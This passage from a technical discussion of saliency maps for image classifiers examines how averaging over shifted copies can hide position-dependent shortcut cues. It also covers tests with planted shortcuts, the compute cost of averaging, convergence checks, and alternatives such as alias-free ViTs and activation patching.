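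Sixteen people then saw an image, the prediction and a saliency map, and had to say which half the network had used. Each person judged both networks with four kinds of map, giving 32 answers per kind.

| Map | Correct answers | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Infidelity-optimal map | 0.88 | 0.00 |

Guessing would give 0.50. The first three results correspond to 15, 16 and 17 correct answers out of 32, which are too close to distinguish from each other or from chance. People could not tell from the raw gradient which half the network had read, so SmoothGrad did not hide that information in this study. Averaging reduced the infidelity (the error in predicting score changes) by about a third, but people still could not tell which half the network had read.

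The infidelity-optimal map clearly helped, but it had a large advantage. Yeh and colleagues optimised it to predict what happens when either the left or the right half of the image changes, which is almost exactly what they asked the participants. The result shows that people can read a map built for the question they are asked, but not that the same method would find a cue whose location nobody knows in advance.

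### Randomised models

In another test with a known answer, the map of a trained network should not resemble the map of a network with random weights. Yeh and colleagues randomised the last layer of a trained ResNet-50 and measured the rank correlation between the maps from before and after. A lower correlation is better.

| Map | Signed values | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
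| SmoothGrad | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Infidelity-optimal map for squares | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Averaging helps slightly with signed values and hurts slightly with absolute values. The high correlations in the second column are expected, because all the earlier layers keep their trained weights. If a pixel strongly affects most of the features that reach the last layer, its derivative will be large for almost any final weights, and only its sign will change.

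In a ViT, randomising the last layer does not change the patch projection, so a grid from the projection would also survive this check. The grid would appear in both maps and raise their correlation. Transformation averaging could then improve the result by removing the grid, without making the map more faithful to the model's decision. Randomising the projection as well is more informative because it changes the texture within each patch but leaves the borders in place, which helps to separate what the network learned from what the architecture imposes.

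A saliency map can pass a test of whether it depends on the model's weights and still omit the main reason for a prediction. For example, a map that marks only a ship's hull may change completely when the weights change, even if the network relied mostly on something else.

### A tag in the corner

Transformation averaging is most likely to hide a cue that works only at one place in the frame. Suppose every ship photograph in a training set has a small printed tag in its top left corner. The network learns to add 3 to the "ship" score only if the tag is within 4 pixels of its usual place, both horizontally and vertically. The ship's hull adds 1 wherever it is. If the raw map assigns each part the amount it adds to the score, the tag gets 75 per cent of the total.

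DAVE shifts a 224-pixel image by up to 22 pixels either way, so there are 45 × 45 = 2,025 possible shifts. Only 9 × 9 = 81 of them keep the tag within range:

81 / 2,025 = 0.04

The averaged map therefore keeps 4 per cent of the tag's credit, or 0.12, and all of the hull's credit of 1. The tag's share falls from 75 per cent to 11 per cent. The map is correct for the surrogate, which averages the network's scores over shifted copies of the photograph, because the tag is seldom in a position that affects the score in those copies. But the original network classified this photograph as a ship mainly because of the tag.

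DAVE uses only 50 random draws, so with shifts alone the tag never lands within range in 0.96⁵⁰ = 13 per cent of maps. If the network cannot recognise the mirrored tag, adding flips makes half the draws that land within range useless. The expected credit then falls to 2 per cent, and 36 per cent of maps show no trace of the tag. Rotation reduces the credit further, because a turn of 20 degrees moves the corner farther than any of the shifts can move it back. A plain coloured block within about 12 pixels of the edge is an exception to the loss from flips, because a wrapped shift can bring its mirror image back across the border to where the block started.

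How much credit a cue loses depends heavily on how exact its position has to be. With a tolerance of 8 pixels instead of 4, shifts alone leave 14 per cent of the credit, and with 16 pixels they leave 54 per cent. A cue that the network recognises anywhere, such as the water around a ship, keeps all its credit. The common practice of training on randomly cropped images varies the tag's position, which should make the network tolerate larger shifts. The risk of hiding a cue is greater for models trained on images with a fixed layout, such as medical scans.

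### Mirrored text and patch-aligned cues

Medical images contain many possible cues of this kind. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) lists text markers, chest drains, surgical skin markings and the letters that label the left and right sides of an X-ray, all of which earlier studies found models exploiting. Flipping a chest X-ray reverses the letters and moves the heart to the wrong side of the body. A map averaged over flips then partly reflects how the network handles anatomy that almost no patient has. Leaving flips out would be safer for such images and for any image containing text.

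A cue can also line up with the patches. JPEG compresses images in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and strong compression leaves faint edges between the blocks. If the photographs of one class had been compressed more strongly than the rest, a ViT could learn to use these edges. Suppose its filters respond to the edges only after shifts by a multiple of 8 pixels, which keep the blocks lined up with the patches. Five of the 45 shifts along each axis are multiples of 8, so averaging keeps 25 / 2,025, or about 1 per cent, of the credit. In the raw map, this cue would look like a regular grid, and most readers would take it for an artefact.

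Wróbel and colleagues defend removing patterns that contribute to the model's behaviour by arguing that these patterns hardly vary between images. This defence works for a texture that appears in every map and favours no class, but not for a tag in the same corner of every ship photograph, which determines the model's answer even though its position never varies. In their preprint, they also recommend DAVE for finding bias and for working out why a model misclassified an image. For those uses, an averaged map can be falsely reassuring if the model relies on a shortcut that depends on its position.

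### Planted shortcuts in recent tests

Several recent studies planted a shortcut in the training data and checked whether attribution maps highlighted it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, adds a 5-by-5-pixel white square to the top left corner of every training image of a car but to no image of a cat. On test images with the square, the brightest point of the map fell on it 96 per cent of the time for a gradient map and 100 per cent for Grad-CAM. On test images without it, where the network's output could still depend on whether the corner held a square, the figures for that corner were 56 and 92 per cent. Grad-CAM, the smoother map, did better, so smoothness alone does not hide a small cue. But Grad-CAM does not average over shifted copies of the image, and its coarse cells may make the corner easier to hit.

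A bright mark on the cue is weaker evidence than it seems, however. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, put a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs and trained convolutional networks under three conditions:

- In the confounded condition, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the class.
- In the balanced condition, half of each class had it, so it carried no information about the class.
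- In the third condition, no training image had it.

The confounded networks learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, a measure of accuracy where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, fell from 92.3 to 79.0 on test images where the watermark no longer predicted the class. Yet in all three conditions, five attribution methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance when the watermark was present. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this relative importance, while whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced condition explained at most 3 per cent.

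Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how conspicuous a feature is. The comparison between confounded and balanced networks supports this well. The networks trained on images without watermarks are weaker evidence, because their AUROC fell from 89.8 to 84.7 on the confounded test images. The watermark evidently affected their scores, so a faithful map could reasonably mark it. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, which hide whether a feature counts for or against a class, and they did not test SmoothGrad or a transformer.

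This result makes averaging harder to test, because a watermark that fades in the averaged map could be either a real shortcut that averaging has hidden or a false alarm that it has removed. To tell which, researchers need the same maps for a second network that saw the watermark equally often in every class. Averaging should preserve the difference between the two networks' maps.

Varying how strongly the model depends on the cue also helps. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block, with one colour per class, to between 0 and 100 per cent of the training images in steps of ten percentage points, and trains a separate classifier at each level. It measures each classifier's dependence on the block by comparing accuracy with and without it. The paper's own attribution method tracked this dependence with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets.

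Rankings can saturate in such tests. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports an experiment that used LRP maps to rank 12 image segments by importance in watermarked pictures of horses and zebras. Once more than 25 per cent of the images had the watermark, its average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the change in accuracy it caused grew from 3.6 to 50 per cent. The maps could show that the network used the watermark but gave little idea of how much. A similar test of transformation averaging would also have to vary how far the cue moves between training images, because the corner example suggests this matters most.

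### Checks on an averaged map

Someone who already has an averaged map can look for hidden cues without training another model. The first step is to subtract the averaged map from the raw one, before taking absolute values, to see what averaging removed. An even grid over the whole picture suggests an artefact, while a compact patch on a label, a caption or a corner needs a closer look.

The individual maps are useful as well as their mean. In the corner example, 4 per cent of the realigned copies give the tag a credit of 3, and the rest give it 0. The tag's mean credit is therefore only 0.12, but its standard deviation is 0.59. The hull has a credit of 1 in every copy, so its standard deviation is 0. A map of the standard deviation would make the tag stand out, though it would also show the patch grid, which moves from copy to copy.

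Plotting the class score against the size of the shift requires no gradients. In the example, the score is 4 for shifts of up to 4 pixels and drops to 1 at 5 pixels. Such a sudden drop means the network depends on something at a fixed position, so the averaged map mixes two kinds of behaviour. A smooth, nearly level curve is more reassuring, although two cues that change in opposite directions could still cancel out.

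The next check tests whether the model relies on areas that averaging removed from the map. The user picks areas that rank high in the raw map but low in the averaged one, fills them in from the surrounding pixels, and runs the model again. Because any edit can disturb the network, the user compares the drop in score with the drop after filling in other areas of the same size and shape. Covering the tag would lower the score by 3, but its credit in the averaged map is only 0.12.

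Deletion is less suitable for a grid spread over the whole image. There the user can add a faint copy of the removed pattern to the photograph and see whether the raw or the averaged map better predicts the new score. The strength of the added pattern matters. Take the earlier score sin(5x) + 0.2 sin(20x) at x = 0, where the raw gradient is 9 and the averaged one is 3.82:

| Change in x | Actual change in score | Raw prediction | Averaged prediction |
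|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 2.70 | 1.15 |

As in the infidelity tests, the raw gradient does best for tiny changes, so the user should choose a change about as large as those expected in practice.

When the suspected shortcut is a known attribute, such as a patient's sex, Achara and colleagues check for it across the whole dataset by comparing the tested model with two others, one trained for the same task on balanced data and one trained to predict the attribute. For each model, they rank the regions of every image by average attribution and take each region's median rank over the test set. If the tested model's ranking is closer to the attribute model's than the balanced model's ranking is, the tested model may be using the shortcut, even one that people cannot see in the images. The procedure works with any attribution method, so a user can run it once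 with raw maps and once with averaged ones. If the resemblance appears with the raw maps but not with the averaged ones, the regions that produced it in the raw maps are worth testing.

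## Compute cost and cheaper ways to remove the patterns

The compute needed for averaging matters when checking a whole dataset with both raw and averaged maps. A plain gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. An average over n copies takes n of each, so compute grows linearly with n. Transforming each copy of the image and reversing the transformation on its map add little to this. Holding the attention weights and gates fixed, as DAVE does, adds no passes and should slightly reduce the compute for the backward pass.

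Memory use does not have to grow with n. DAVE processes one copy at a time, and for a 224 × 224 colour image its running total holds 150,528 numbers, or about 0.6 megabytes, whether n is 5 or 500. Adding a second running total, of the squares, is enough to compute a map of the standard deviation. Running several copies as a batch is usually faster on a GPU, but the memory needed for the network's intermediate results grows with the batch size.

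### Measured times

In the DAVE preprint, Wróbel and colleagues give no wall-clock times. They state only how the amount of computation grows, and acknowledge that averaging takes more computation than using the raw gradient. Muzellec and colleagues timed several methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, using an Nvidia T4, a modest data-centre GPU. The last column of the table scales their ViT times up to 50,000 images.

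| Method | ResNet50, 100 images | ViT, 100 images | ViT, 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.78 s | 0.45 s | 4 minutes |
| Plain gradient, filtered | 0.89 s | 0.46 s | 4 minutes |
| SmoothGrad | 46.6 s | 26.4 s | 3.7 hours |
| RISE | 626 s | 487 s | 2.8 days |

SmoothGrad took about 60 times as long as the plain gradient on both networks, which is roughly how long 50 copies and some overhead would take. RISE needs no gradients, but it runs the network on so many masked images that it took 800 to 1,100 times as long. Small differences in these timings mean little. For example, Guided Backpropagation was faster with the filter (7.05 seconds) than without it (8.25 seconds).

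Computing DAVE maps for 50,000 images, the size of ImageNet's validation set, with 50 copies of each takes 2.5 million forward passes and as many backward passes. If each pair of passes takes about as long as in SmoothGrad, the whole run takes nearly four hours on the T4. Explaining a second class for every image, such as the correct class when the model predicted the wrong one, adds another 2.5 million backward passes, but both classes can share the forward passes.

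Newer hardware shortens this considerably. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports about 1.6 milliseconds per gradient step for ResNet101, a deeper convolutional network, on an Nvidia A100. If that figure is per image, 2.5 million steps take 66 minutes. The paper omits SmoothGrad from its timings, calling it "extremely slow" because it needs a separate pass for every copy. But Integrated Gradients, which the paper does time, also needs a gradient at every step, and Muzellec and colleagues found that it took 42.7 seconds, compared with 46.6 for SmoothGrad.

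A quarter of a second hardly matters to someone inspecting a single photograph. The computing time is an obstacle mainly for repeated audits and for systems that must explain every decision as they make it. An auditor can reduce it by computing raw maps for the whole dataset and averaging only for the images that need a closer look.

### How many copies are enough

Wróbel and colleagues used 50 copies in all their experiments because using more did not noticeably improve their evaluation scores. They also studied convergence on 6,000 ImageNet photographs with three ViTs. After each new copy, they summed the absolute changes in the running average over the whole map. This sum fell to around 1 after about 100 copies.

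The scores are a better reason than the convergence curve, because the running average settles even when it is still inaccurate. If Aₙ is the average after n copies and Mₙ is the newest map, then

Aₙ − Aₙ₋₁ = (Mₙ − Aₙ₋₁) / n

Dividing by n shrinks each change to the running average, however much the maps disagree. If one pixel's value has standard deviation s across copies, the latest change is about s/n, but the remaining error is about s/√n. After 50 copies these are 0.02s and 0.14s, so the error is seven times the change. After 100 copies it is ten times. A user who watches the running average should therefore multiply the latest change by √n before deciding whether it is small enough.

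Comparing two independent averages is safer. *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, checked RISE in both ways with 32 to 1,024 masks. The estimate's correlation with itself rose from about 0.30 to 1.00, which makes the map look finished. Maps from independent sets of masks correlated at 0.06 with 32 masks and still only at 0.68 with 1,024. The check covered just a few cases, but the numbers fit a standard formula. If two independent averages correlate at r, averages over k times as many samples should correlate at

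kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For a starting value of 0.06 and 32 times as many masks, the formula gives 0.67, almost exactly the measured value. To reach 0.95, the tool would need about nine times as many masks again, or about 9,200.

The same test works for a saliency map and requires no extra copies. The user averages the odd-numbered and even-numbered copies separately and correlates the two maps. If the halves of a 50-copy run correlate at 0.90, the formula with k = 2 gives 0.95 for the full average. If that is too low, the user can add more copies.

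None of this measures faithfulness. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) treats averaging over noisy copies and over otherwise altered copies as the same problem, estimating the mean of a distribution that the user picks. A larger n only brings the map closer to that mean. In the example of the tag in the corner, more copies bring the tag's credit closer to 0.12, although the tag added 3 to the score. A patch grid that appears in the map of every noisy copy even raises the correlation between the two halves.

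### Choosing the shifts instead of drawing them

Wróbel and colleagues suggest more efficient sampling to reduce DAVE's compute cost. If the image is shifted k pixels right and k pixels down for each k from 0 to 15, then after realignment each vertical grid line falls once on every column position within a patch, and each horizontal line once on every row position. These 16 copies therefore flatten any fixed grid of straight lines completely, whereas 50 random shifts typically leave about 15 per cent of the amplitude of a 16-pixel wave. The same 16 shifts would turn a fixed pattern of one bright dot per patch into faint diagonal stripes, and flattening that pattern would take all 256 shifts.

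Ercan's experiments on street scenes give some support for planned shifts over random ones. A single pass scored 52.90 at labelling the scenes. Four random shifts of less than a patch raised the score to 53.00, and four planned half-patch shifts raised it to 53.53. Eight planned shifts gave no further gain, and 16 gave 53.58. The time per image rose almost in proportion to the number of passes, from 20.8 milliseconds for one to 87.5 for four and 347 for 16. The differences in score are small and concern predictions, which probably vary less between copies than gradients do. Four shifts are therefore unlikely to be enough for a saliency map, which also has speckle to average out.

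To reduce compute, Ercan averaged the patch tokens of the shifted copies and ran the transformer, the most compute-intensive part of the network, only once. On a model trained on synthetic scenes, this lowered the score to 44.48, from 51.94 for an ordinary single pass. The transformer evidently works poorly on averaged tokens, so the averaging has to come after it.

### Filtering or blurring a single map

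FORGrad needs only one gradient and a Fourier transform per image. Most of its computation goes into the search for a cut-off, which the user must repeat for every combination of network and attribution method. On a ViT, the filter usually helps little and cannot fully remove the patch grid without losing fine detail.

Blurring the finished map is simpler still. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compared blurring with SmoothGrad, run with 15 noisy copies and the best of several noise levels, on composites of several photographs. On VGG11, a convolutional network, blurred maps placed significantly more of their mass in the correct photograph. Blurring did not help gradient times input on ResNet-18. The VGG11 result supports the earlier calculation that blurring alone can raise a grid score.

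*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* also avoids repeated noisy passes, by using a formula to soften the network's hard on-off gates during the backward pass. Like noise averaging, this should leave any grid pattern from the patch projection in place.

### Building a network without a fixed grid

Convolutional stems, register tokens and smoother activation functions add little compute to an explanation, but the developer has to choose them before training. Register tokens and smoother activation functions do not change the patch projection. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) makes the projection equivariant to rotations and reflections. Rotations and reflections can leave the patch borders where they were, so this design does not solve the problem of small shifts.

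*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) goes further and replaces every part of a transformer that treats a shifted image differently. Several convolutional layers shrink the image gradually instead of in a single jump of 16 pixels, and a filter removes the detail that each smaller grid cannot represent. The shrinking is gradual because one filter strict enough for the whole jump would destroy too much detail. The attention layers compare feature channels across the whole image instead of comparing patches with each other. A wrapped shift moves the values in a channel but does not change sums over all positions, so the attention weights stay the same. The network has no positional embeddings.

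The larger of their two models classified 81.8 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, against 82.0 for the model it was based on. After a random wrapped shift by whole pixels, its prediction stayed the same for 99.5 per cent of images, against 91.4 for the original. Training on eight GPUs took 487 hours instead of 69. The extra 3,300 or so GPU-hours would be enough for roughly 900 audits of the kind described above, even on the slower T4, so averaging takes far less compute when the network already exists.

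The experiments also tested predictions, not saliency maps. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that a network's gradients can change while its prediction stays the same. In Michaeli and Soudry's comparison model, whole-pixel shifts did not change the prediction for any image, because the model positions its sampling grid according to the image. If its gradients have a checkerboard pattern, the pattern will move with the image. The saliency map would then be equivariant but still have an artefact, which transformation averaging would preserve.

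### Keeping the map at patch resolution

The remaining option is to give up detail within patches. Chefer-LRP scores whole patches, and the compute it needs does not grow with a number of samples. DAVE beat it by 1.3 to 13.5 points in grid score, depending on the model. Whether that gain justifies 50 times as many passes therefore depends heavily on the model, and on whether the reader needs detail finer than a patch.

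Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, propose a method called CAAP that uses no gradients at all. It works with activations, the values that the network computes for each token at each layer:

1. Run the photograph and a blank image through the ViT and store the activations of both.
2. In the blank image's run, replace the activations of one patch and its eight neighbours with those from the photograph, throughout the first two-thirds of the layers.
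3. Finish the run and record the class score, which becomes the score of the central patch.
4. Repeat for every patch.

For a ViT-B/16 this means 196 forward passes, but one enlarged pass can replace them. Izadi and colleagues add a separate class token for each patch. Each token attends to the photograph's activations for its own block and the blank image's activations everywhere else. If the blank image's activations are stored in advance, each photograph needs one ordinary pass and one enlarged pass. A further approximation, which reuses the blank patches' share of the attention, cuts the number of operations about tenfold. On four models it changed the insertion-minus-deletion score by at most about 1.1 points, less than the uncertainty of 2 to 3 points. They give no wall-clock times either.

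On three of four large ViTs, CAAP had a better insertion-minus-deletion score than all nine older methods. On ViT-L/16, for example, it scored 30.8 and the next best method scored 22.8. On the fourth model, DeiT3-L, CAAP came second, with 33.3 against 35.8. The comparison did not include SmoothGrad or DAVE.

Because CAAP never moves the photograph, a tag in the corner stays in the position the network relies on. The tag should therefore keep its score if the network can recognise it without the rest of the picture. CAAP has trouble with two patches that matter only in combination, unless they are close enough to fit in one block. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not fully capture such interactions. The blocks also blur the map, because a mark within a single patch raises the scores of an area 48 pixels wide.

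A patch's activations can also contain information from elsewhere in the image, because self-attention mixes the tokens before CAAP copies them. The high-norm tokens in DINOv2 are an extreme case, because they store information about the whole image in patches of plain background. Copying such a token from a patch of sky into a blank image could give that patch a high class score. This may be why CAAP's brightest point fell on the object in only 41 per cent of images for DINOv2-L, compared with 73 to 83 per cent for the other three models.
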